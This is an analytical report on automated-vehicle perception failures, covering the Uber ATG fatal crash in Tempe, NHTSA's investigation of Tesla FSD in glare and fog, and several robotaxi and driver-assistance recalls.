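ATG had chosen to reduce false alarms at the risk of missing obstacles, and relied on the operator to respond to what the system missed. It had some reason to worry about abrupt braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

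### What braking could still have achieved

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Adding up the distance it covered at the recorded speeds puts it about 22.3 m from Herzberg. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed *v* at impact would follow from

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3

which gives 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

The jerk limit makes the result much worse. With deceleration growing from zero at 5 m/s³, the car's speed after *t* seconds is 19.3 − 2.5t², and the distance it has covered is 19.3t − (5/6)t³. The car would cover 22.3 m in 1.23 seconds, before its deceleration reached 7 m/s², and would still be doing about 35 mph. The table also includes two more cases, one with the higher jerk limit that ATG adopted after the crash and one with the car's maximum braking, which Tempe police measured at 0.92 times the acceleration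 due to gravity, or about 9 m/s².

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops less than 2 m short |

These figures assume that the brakes respond without delay and that speed changed evenly between the recorded points. In the last case, a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the whole margin. The rows with a jerk limit also start from zero deceleration, although the car was already slowing gently for its turn. Including that deceleration would lower the 35 mph figure to about 31. Braking would also have delayed the car's arrival. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given Herzberg about 0.4 seconds more to get clear, enough to walk about half a metre.

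At this range, the rule against braking only to lessen a crash mattered less than it first appears. If Uber had dropped that rule but kept the old jerk limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian with about 80% of the energy it had at 39 mph. An impact at 17 mph would have had about 20% of that energy.

Earlier recognition would have made a far bigger difference. Predicting the pedestrian's path correctly one second sooner would have helped about as much as removing every limit on the brakes. About 2.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 42 m away and could have stopped within ATG's braking limits, without an emergency or any suppression of braking. At that point, however, the software had labelled her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

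### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. A video-streaming account in her name was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. Footage from inside the car shows her looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but its records show no interaction near the time of the crash.

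An attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 m from the crash site, as Herzberg was entering the left lane. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That deadline seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. By the arithmetic above, full braking might just have worked as late as 1.2 seconds before impact, but the operator looked up about one second before.

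The NTSB also found that ATG contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

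ATG had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. In the footage it did review between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

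Prosecutors originally charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could later become a misdemeanour, according to LAist.

### Supervision or design

The argument for blaming supervision is that the software was unfinished and still being tested. Everyone involved expected it to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. She had a clear view of Herzberg, and ATG had trained her to watch for jaywalkers. If she had been watching the road, Herzberg would probably have lived.

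However, ATG had given her a job that people do badly. The NTSB cited decades of research showing that humans are poor at monitoring automation and are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. ATG also made her the only safeguard when the software withheld braking, and didn't have the software warn her when that happened. IEEE Spectrum blamed "a cascade of poor design decisions" for the car's inability to respond properly.

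ATG had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, because its radars used the same frequencies as ATG's and the Volvo's brake module could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. The factory system prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

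Those results may be too favourable. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The system's stated maximum speed reduction was also only 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, too little to slow a car from about 44 mph to below 10 mph. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, give the results some support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

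Either an attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the death, so both explanations hold up. Poor supervision best explains why nobody intervened, but it doesn't explain why intervention was needed when the car had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds. Better supervision also wouldn't help a car with nobody at the wheel. The software's design is therefore the more useful explanation for understanding perception failures. It is easy to miss in the official account because the statement of probable cause omits the fact that the software mislabelled Herzberg. That appears only in the separate findings, where the NTSB faulted ATG for not managing a limitation it should have expected.

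### ATG's changes and its claim about the new software

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
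- ATG removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after ATG moved its own radars to another frequency.
- Each car carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

ATG told investigators that these changes had not increased false alarms. But it had tested them only at speeds up to 25 mph, which give the car more time to check a hazard than it had at 45 mph.

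The company also reran the Tempe sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car would have begun braking more than four seconds before that impact and avoided her.

If the label came that early, the rest of the claim is easy to accept, because stopping from 45 mph within 88 m takes a deceleration of only about 2.3 m/s², a third of ATG's cap. The label is more doubtful, because ATG ran the simulation itself, on a crash that its engineers had studied for months, and the NTSB reported the result as the company's own account. One success on a known case does not show how often the new software would recognise other people in other places.

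### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, all about oversight and safety management. It did not recommend any particular change to perception or braking. It asked ATG to finish setting up a formal safety management system, and Arizona to have experts review each developer's safety plan before allowing tests. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked NHTSA to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

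NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory, replying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information from a safety perspective and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. Another company has since acquired ATG, and the recommendation to ATG was closed in April 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

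Some states acted sooner. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which calls for a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. But NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* notes that there are still no federal risk-management requirements for testing on public roads. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal government was developing new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

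## A defect investigation: Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

In Tempe, lidar and radar detected the pedestrian, but the software mislabelled her. An NHTSA investigation of Tesla concerns an earlier stage of perception, where glare, fog or dust degrades the camera image and the software neither detects the problem nor warns the driver in time. The software, sold as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) and more recently as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras.

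### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened case PE24031 on 17 October 2024. Under the Standing General Order, Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles with the software. The agency wanted to know how well FSD detected and responded to poor visibility, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla's updates had changed.

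NHTSA's previous investigation, into Tesla's simpler Autopilot system, had found 467 crashes and 14 deaths. The agency closed it in April 2024, after Tesla issued a recall to strengthen its checks on driver attention. Krisher (2024), in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, quotes Michael Brooks of the non-profit Center for Auto Safety, who thought the agency had put the responsibility on the driver in the Autopilot case and was now asking whether the car itself could detect hazards.

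"PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, reported two injuries, perhaps because NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person. In its new opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA raised its estimate to 3,203,754 vehicles. It kept the same list of models and added the 2026 model year.

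### The Rimrock crash

The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to a state police account reported by KQED, an earlier two-vehicle collision had closed one lane. Two people had stopped in a Toyota 4Runner and were helping to control traffic when a Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of them, Johna Story, 71, who died at the scene. The police put the crash just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, while NHTSA dates it 28 November. Both may be right, because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.

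The sun affected people as well as cameras that afternoon. A post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, quotes news coverage in which a police spokesman said glare had contributed to the first collision too, and that police had not charged the Tesla's driver because the sun was in his eyes. The blog adds that the crash record still lists the driver as at fault for going too fast for the conditions. In a witness statement that Carscoops quotes, the driver wrote that by the time he saw the stopped cars, "I had no place to go to avoid them."

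Carscoops also describes video from the car, which Bloomberg obtained. Sunlight on the horizon hides the road, but a car in the right lane visibly slows down, other vehicles are stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves at the traffic. If FSD's cameras captured these signs of trouble, the glare hid only part of the scene, and the software also failed to act on what remained visible. It is unclear from the video whether they did, because a recording may look better or worse than the data the software received.

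The police report does not mention FSD. The evidence that the software was in use comes from Tesla's report to NHTSA. Nothing public shows whether FSD warned the driver or was still steering at impact. The car veered left and then back towards the road before the collision, and either the driver or the software could have steered it that way.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. A trial might have put the car's data on the public record.

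Much less is known about the other eight crashes. NHTSA's summaries give report numbers for seven of the nine but don't describe the crashes individually. Anyone can look up those reports, but companies can redact them. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise this problem about other Tesla cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

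### The alleged defect

In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. That description was broad enough to cover a car that lost its view, misread the scene or braked too late. In 2026 NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect to a failure, in reduced visibility, of FSD's degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

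Every camera loses its view in some conditions. Under the new wording, a Level 2 system can lose its view without being defective, as long as the software detects the loss and warns the driver in time. Tesla could therefore fix the alleged defect by making FSD warn drivers earlier, without improving the cameras. Better cameras would reduce the need for warnings, but they would not fix it if the system still gave no warning when the cameras lost their view.

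How early a warning must come depends on speed. Suppose the driver takes *r* seconds to react and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared. A car travelling at *v* covers *vr* metres before the brakes act and *v*²/2*a* metres while they slow it to a stop. Dividing the total by *v* gives the latest useful alert, in seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at constant speed:

t = r + v/(2a)

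The table uses a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the cap in the Uber test car.

| Speed | Distance needed after the alert | Latest useful alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 mph | 69 m | 3.4 seconds before impact |
| 65 mph | 118 m | 4.1 seconds |
| 75 mph | 147 m | 4.4 seconds |

A driver who is looking away or squinting into the sun would need longer to react. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, states that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect the impairment or did not alert the driver until "immediately before the crash occurred". The agency does not say how many seconds that was, but an alert that late would be of little use at any of these speeds.

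The software can't time its alert by an obstacle it may not have detected. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions where FSD either failed to detect its own degraded state or warned the driver too late. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it. The agency doesn't say how many such crashes there were, or whether the nine include them, so the finding may not apply to Rimrock.

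The glare or fog itself therefore has to trigger the alert. If glare sets in when a vehicle travelling at 65 mph is 200 m from a stopped car, the vehicle reaches the car in 6.9 seconds. The driver needs the last 4.1 seconds, so the software has 2.8 seconds to detect that the image has failed and sound the alert.

### Cameras only

Teslas used to carry a forward radar as well as cameras, but in mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, an approach it called Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detection system at the same time and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Tesla dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned the chief executive, Elon Musk, that rain or sun could block the cameras and cause crashes.

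Musk gave his reasons for relying on cameras alone in private messages that Electrek's editor later published. He accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. He thought ordinary radar added more noise than information, so using only cameras would be safer. Electrek replies that high-resolution car radars were available then and are common now.

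Both sides have some support in physics, since glare and fog barely affect radar, but ordinary car radar has trouble with stationary objects. Radar would probably have been most useful for tracking a moving vehicle ahead. It is less clear that the radar Tesla removed would have prevented the Rimrock crash, because the 4Runner had stopped.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its information request of 2 July 2026, NHTSA called the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA asked for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments.

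The document is not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar caught hazards that cameras missed, which would suggest that Tesla knew of a safety gap when it sold the cars. But this is a guess from the title, which could also fit a review of old cases in which radar had helped, or a proposal that Tesla considered and rejected for good reasons. NHTSA's description is better evidence because the agency has the document, but it did not say what Tesla concluded.

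### The update of June 2024

Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The one-day gap makes a connection likely, though NHTSA does not claim that the report led to the update.

Tesla told the agency that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. That is much weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and Tesla made the assessment itself, knowing how each crash had ended. Tesla claimed no benefit in the other six. NHTSA's summary doesn't specify whether Tesla ruled out a benefit in those crashes or lacked the data to tell, though Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* treats this as an admission that the update would not have helped.

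When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it said its concerns covered the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It named no crash in which the updated version had failed, and it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The public evidence is therefore stronger against the original software than against the update.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD in use, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Degradation that the software fails to detect is especially hard to find in a company's records. A search for crashes that followed a degradation alert, for example, would miss every crash without one. NHTSA has not said how Tesla searched.

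NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests. It covers crashes in which FSD was in use at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began, including those in which the Tesla contributed to another vehicle's collision without touching it. The letter again limits reduced visibility to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and NHTSA adds in a footnote that exposure compensation may correct for light shining into a camera. A low sun therefore counts only if the camera cannot compensate for it.

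Several requests concern a claim Tesla made on an earnings call in April 2025. According to NHTSA, the company said it had developed a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation glare causes. A camera normally turns its sensor readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which discards detail that software can keep by using the original readings. Suppose the sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and the picture has 256, so that every 16 sensor levels become one. Readings of 3,001 and 3,007 then both become 187, and a faint outline between them disappears from the picture.

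But if the sun has saturated both pixels, both readings are 4,095 and there is no difference to keep. Photon counting could reduce the harm from glare but seems unlikely to eliminate it. NHTSA asked Tesla to what extent the feature "mitigates or eliminates" such conditions, which cars have it, and whether it would have improved FSD's response in each crash.

NHTSA also asked about two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It did not explain how they work, but it asked for their training data, classification thresholds and counts of correct and false detections, which suggests that both are trained classifiers that judge whether the camera view is good enough. The agency also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, since a classifier trained on few examples of dust may not recognise it.

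These classifiers face the same threshold trade-off as an object detector, and drivers may learn to ignore the alerts if too many are false alarms. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased missed detections. Such changes could make a car more dangerous on a few days even if they made it more pleasant to drive on most.

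In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so drivers notice it only if they look at the screen. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain why it made the change and to provide any studies of how it affected drivers. The change could not have contributed to the Rimrock crash, which happened the year before. The agency has not said whether any of the other eight cars had it.

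NHTSA also asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it disengages. It asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also wanted to know which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, though Tesla can answer that only for conditions it has thought to test.

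Finally, the agency listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post that said the software struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a driver asked about texting, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

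A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when the sun is low. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It inferred this from the reported circumstances and has published no interviews with the drivers. Some of the statements date from 2025 or later, so they cannot have influenced what the Rimrock driver expected.

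The agency had raised the same concern before, in a 2025 email to Tesla. In it, Tanya Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation, objected to the promotion of FSD to drowsy drivers and pointed out that Tesla's own manuals require an attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. That agrees with SAE's definition of Level 2, and a driver can see glare or fog without help from the software.

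The driver can't see the camera image. A camera may lose the road while the driver still has a clear view, for instance when condensation forms inside its housing. Electrek says Tesla's software sometimes fails to detect this problem. If the car keeps steering smoothly, the driver has no hint that anything is wrong. When the sun dazzles the driver as well, as it did at Rimrock, the human backup fails in the same conditions as the software. An alert then helps only if it comes early enough for the driver to slow down before the view is gone. Tesla's argument is therefore right about who is responsible, but it does not show that drivers can supervise the software without a timely warning.

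Tesla also says it has made improvements. On an earnings call in April 2026, its head of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company had changed the cameras some months earlier. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said recent software makes FSD unavailable if a camera can't see clearly "because of residue buildup, or what have you", according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. That should help with dirty lenses, but it is less clear what happens when a car with clean lenses turns into the sun while driving. Executives said on the same call that Tesla was still working with NHTSA, TTNews reports.

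Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked on 5 August for six more weeks to answer eight of the questions and that the agency agreed the next day. The new deadline of 23 September applied to the questions on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking, among others. Answers about the alert colours, the failsafe classifiers and the public statements were still due in August.

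As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case. Tesla may still have replied, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, although they must also file a redacted public version. A company that doesn't answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

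Electrek reports that NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 for this one. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to Marquette.

### What nine crashes can establish

A few well-recorded crashes can show that a failure exists and how it happens. If the logs of several cars show a washed-out image, no alert and an undetected vehicle ahead, investigators can identify the mechanism without thousands more crashes. Drivers regularly encounter low sun, fog and dust, so Tesla can't easily dismiss these crashes as freak events.

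The nine crashes can't show how often the detection system fails, because NHTSA's sample leaves out the drives that ended safely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that FSD cars meet a hazard in blinding glare 1,000 times and the software gives a timely warning 990 times. One of the warned drivers crashes anyway, as do five of the ten who get no warning. Investigators who look only at the six crashes then find that the software gave no warning in five of them, although it worked 99% of the time. The true success rate could be far lower, and even a 1% failure rate could be unacceptable across more than three million vehicles.

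Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would not measure risk any better, because some owners use FSD every day and others have tried it once, and the crash count may be incomplete. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven in each mode since July 2024, which would be a more useful denominator. But those figures would start after the Rimrock crash and would not separate miles in glare or fog from miles in clear weather.

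The crashes also do not show that FSD handles glare worse than people do. At Rimrock, the sun had contributed to one collision before the Tesla arrived. A fair comparison would need crash rates for human drivers and for FSD on similar roads in similar light.

Tesla has changed the software and the cameras since some of these crashes, so the findings may not apply to the cars it sells now. To assess those cars, NHTSA would need results from the current software and cameras, including drives in which the cameras lost visibility but the car did not crash.

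## Recalls and investigations over unfamiliar objects: trailers, towed trucks, gates and flooded roads

Driving systems have also hit trailers, buses, poles and gates that were in plain view, and in 2026 a robotaxi drove into floodwater that its software had already detected. Most of the evidence on these cases comes from NTSB and NHTSA investigations and recall filings. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a Part 573 report describing the defect, its cause and the remedy. The company writes it, so it is usually shorter and less independent than an NTSB report.

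### Crossing trailers: Williston and Delray Beach

On the clear, dry afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system steering. A tractor-trailer turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer without slowing, and the impact tore off the car's roof and killed its driver, Joshua Brown.

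The car had a forward camera and a radar. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which suggests that the camera image had little contrast. Elon Musk said that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. A high trailer seen from the side resembles such a sign because both are wide reflecting surfaces with open space underneath, and a coarse radar beam measures height poorly.

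The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. A sharper image might therefore not have helped. This makes the Williston crash mainly a case of misreading an object and, in the terms of ISO 21448, an insufficiency in the specification. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that the industry had designed the emergency braking of the time to prevent rear-end crashes, and that the technology was not expected to handle crossing traffic.

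On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 at 69 mph hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver, Jeremy Banner. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. Since the Williston crash, Tesla had replaced its supplier's camera system with its own cameras and software. The NTSB found that the new system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and neither warned Banner nor braked. The crash happened before sunrise, so poor light may have contributed, but Tesla told investigators that the car's collision warning and emergency braking were still not designed for crossing traffic.

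In both cases the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too heavily on the automation, and it also criticised Tesla's design. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. After Williston the NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and it repeated the request after Delray Beach. Autopilot was designed for highways without junctions, where trailers don't cross, so the restriction would have prevented its use on both roads even with its perception unchanged.

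### Stopped vehicles: emergency scenes and Ford BlueCruise

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Human drivers recognize these as warnings, but in a camera image taken at night, flashing lights also appear as small, very bright spots against a dark background.

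By June 2022, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had found 16 crashes at such scenes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. The forward collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. Where NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

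The cars had therefore often detected an obstacle, but far too late. It is unclear from the warnings whether the software failed to recognise the stopped vehicle earlier or recognised it but did not respond to it, because a separate emergency function can sound an alert when Autopilot's cruise control has not responded. The case grew into the wider Autopilot investigation that found 467 crashes. In 211, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

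In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over driver attention, but it did not promise that the recall would improve the cars' recognition of stopped vehicles. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry in April 2024, partly because cars with the recall update had continued to crash.

Ford's BlueCruise, also a Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving on mapped highways while a camera tracks the driver's eyes. In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using it hit a stationary car on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing one person. In March another hit stationary vehicles on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing two. Both crashes happened at night. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 and in January 2025 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 129,222 vehicles.

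The system's design may explain this. According to NHTSA, Ford had set the adaptive cruise control not to respond to reports of stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to limit false detections at long range. Designers usually accept some missed objects to reduce false braking, but this rule excludes all stationary objects at those speeds. A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 70 m to stop at 7 metres per second squared, and it may have no room left by the time it has slowed below 62 mph without help from the cruise control.

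If the radar detected the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the system failed because its design led it to respond wrongly. Darkness may also have contributed by keeping the camera from confirming the cars. NHTSA's summary is consistent with both explanations, since it also mentions insufficient illumination as a limit on the system.

### A bending bus and a pickup facing backwards

Driverless fleets have no human to catch such errors. On 23 March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a pivot. Cruise updated the software in all 300 of its vehicles within two days of the crash and later issued a recall.

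The robotaxi had earlier seen both sections of the articulated bus and correctly recognised that it could bend. Then the rear section blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the hidden front section's path and assumed that the rear would follow it. The car relied on this prediction although the rear was visibly slowing down, and it braked too late. This counts as a misread object, even though the software identified the bus correctly and only got its motion wrong. Cruise reported that the fix removed the error. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the fleet never built up a long record with the fix.

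Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made a similar error with a towed vehicle. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. The pickup stayed angled across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane as it was towed. Waymo said its software had incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move, and recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

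Many prediction methods rely on the fact that a car with its wheels straight moves along its own length, but a vehicle towed at an angle does not. Suppose a towed pickup moves straight down the road at 10 metres per second while pointing 10 degrees to one side. Software that assumes it will travel the way it points, or exactly the opposite way, will predict that after three seconds it will be 30 × sin(10°), or about 5.2 m, to the side of its actual path. That is more than a lane's width, so the planner would treat the lane as about to clear. Waymo has not published its prediction method, and the real error may have been more complicated.

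A few minutes after the first collision, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The two robotaxis ran the same software and encountered the same scene, whereas two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake about one truck. A scene that is very rare across all roads can therefore cause several crashes in a day if it stays where one fleet operates.

### Poles, gates and chains

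In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self driving vehicles for software map updates* (2024) reports that the crash damaged the car but injured no one. The poles along the alley stood at road level, with no kerb in front of them.

The car had detected the pole, but Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, that the software had given the pole a low damage score and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. A planner compares paths by adding up penalties for things such as discomfort, delay and contact with objects. If the penalty for contact is low enough, a path through a wooden pole can have a lower total penalty than stopping short of it. A low score makes sense for a plastic bag or a weed,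 which a car can safely drive over.

The crash could count as a misread object if the software took the pole for something soft, or as a wrong response if it recognised the pole but underestimated the damage a collision would cause. Waymo's remedy changed both the software's response to poles and the map. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety-engineering blog, notes that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the crash required a pullover and a pole in the same place. It also questions how a low damage score for poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, a question the filing does not address.

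By Waymo's count, its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, noting that a competent driver would be expected to avoid some of the objects the cars hit. A year later, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) for 1,212 vehicles with software released before 7 November 2024. The agency closed the investigation in July 2025.

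A chain is harder to detect than a pole. A lidar whose beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically leaves 3.5 cm gaps between them at 20 m, so a horizontal chain 1 cm thick can fall between two beams. If a few points do land on the chain, they look much like noise. A closed gate is large, but it may have open space between its bars, and if the map shows a driveway there, the road appears to continue. Failing to detect a chain is close to losing the signal, while failing to recognize a gate is misreading an object. Waymo addressed both problems in one recall.

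### The flood recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026) reports that it ended up in a creek. The recall filing leaves out what happened to the car.

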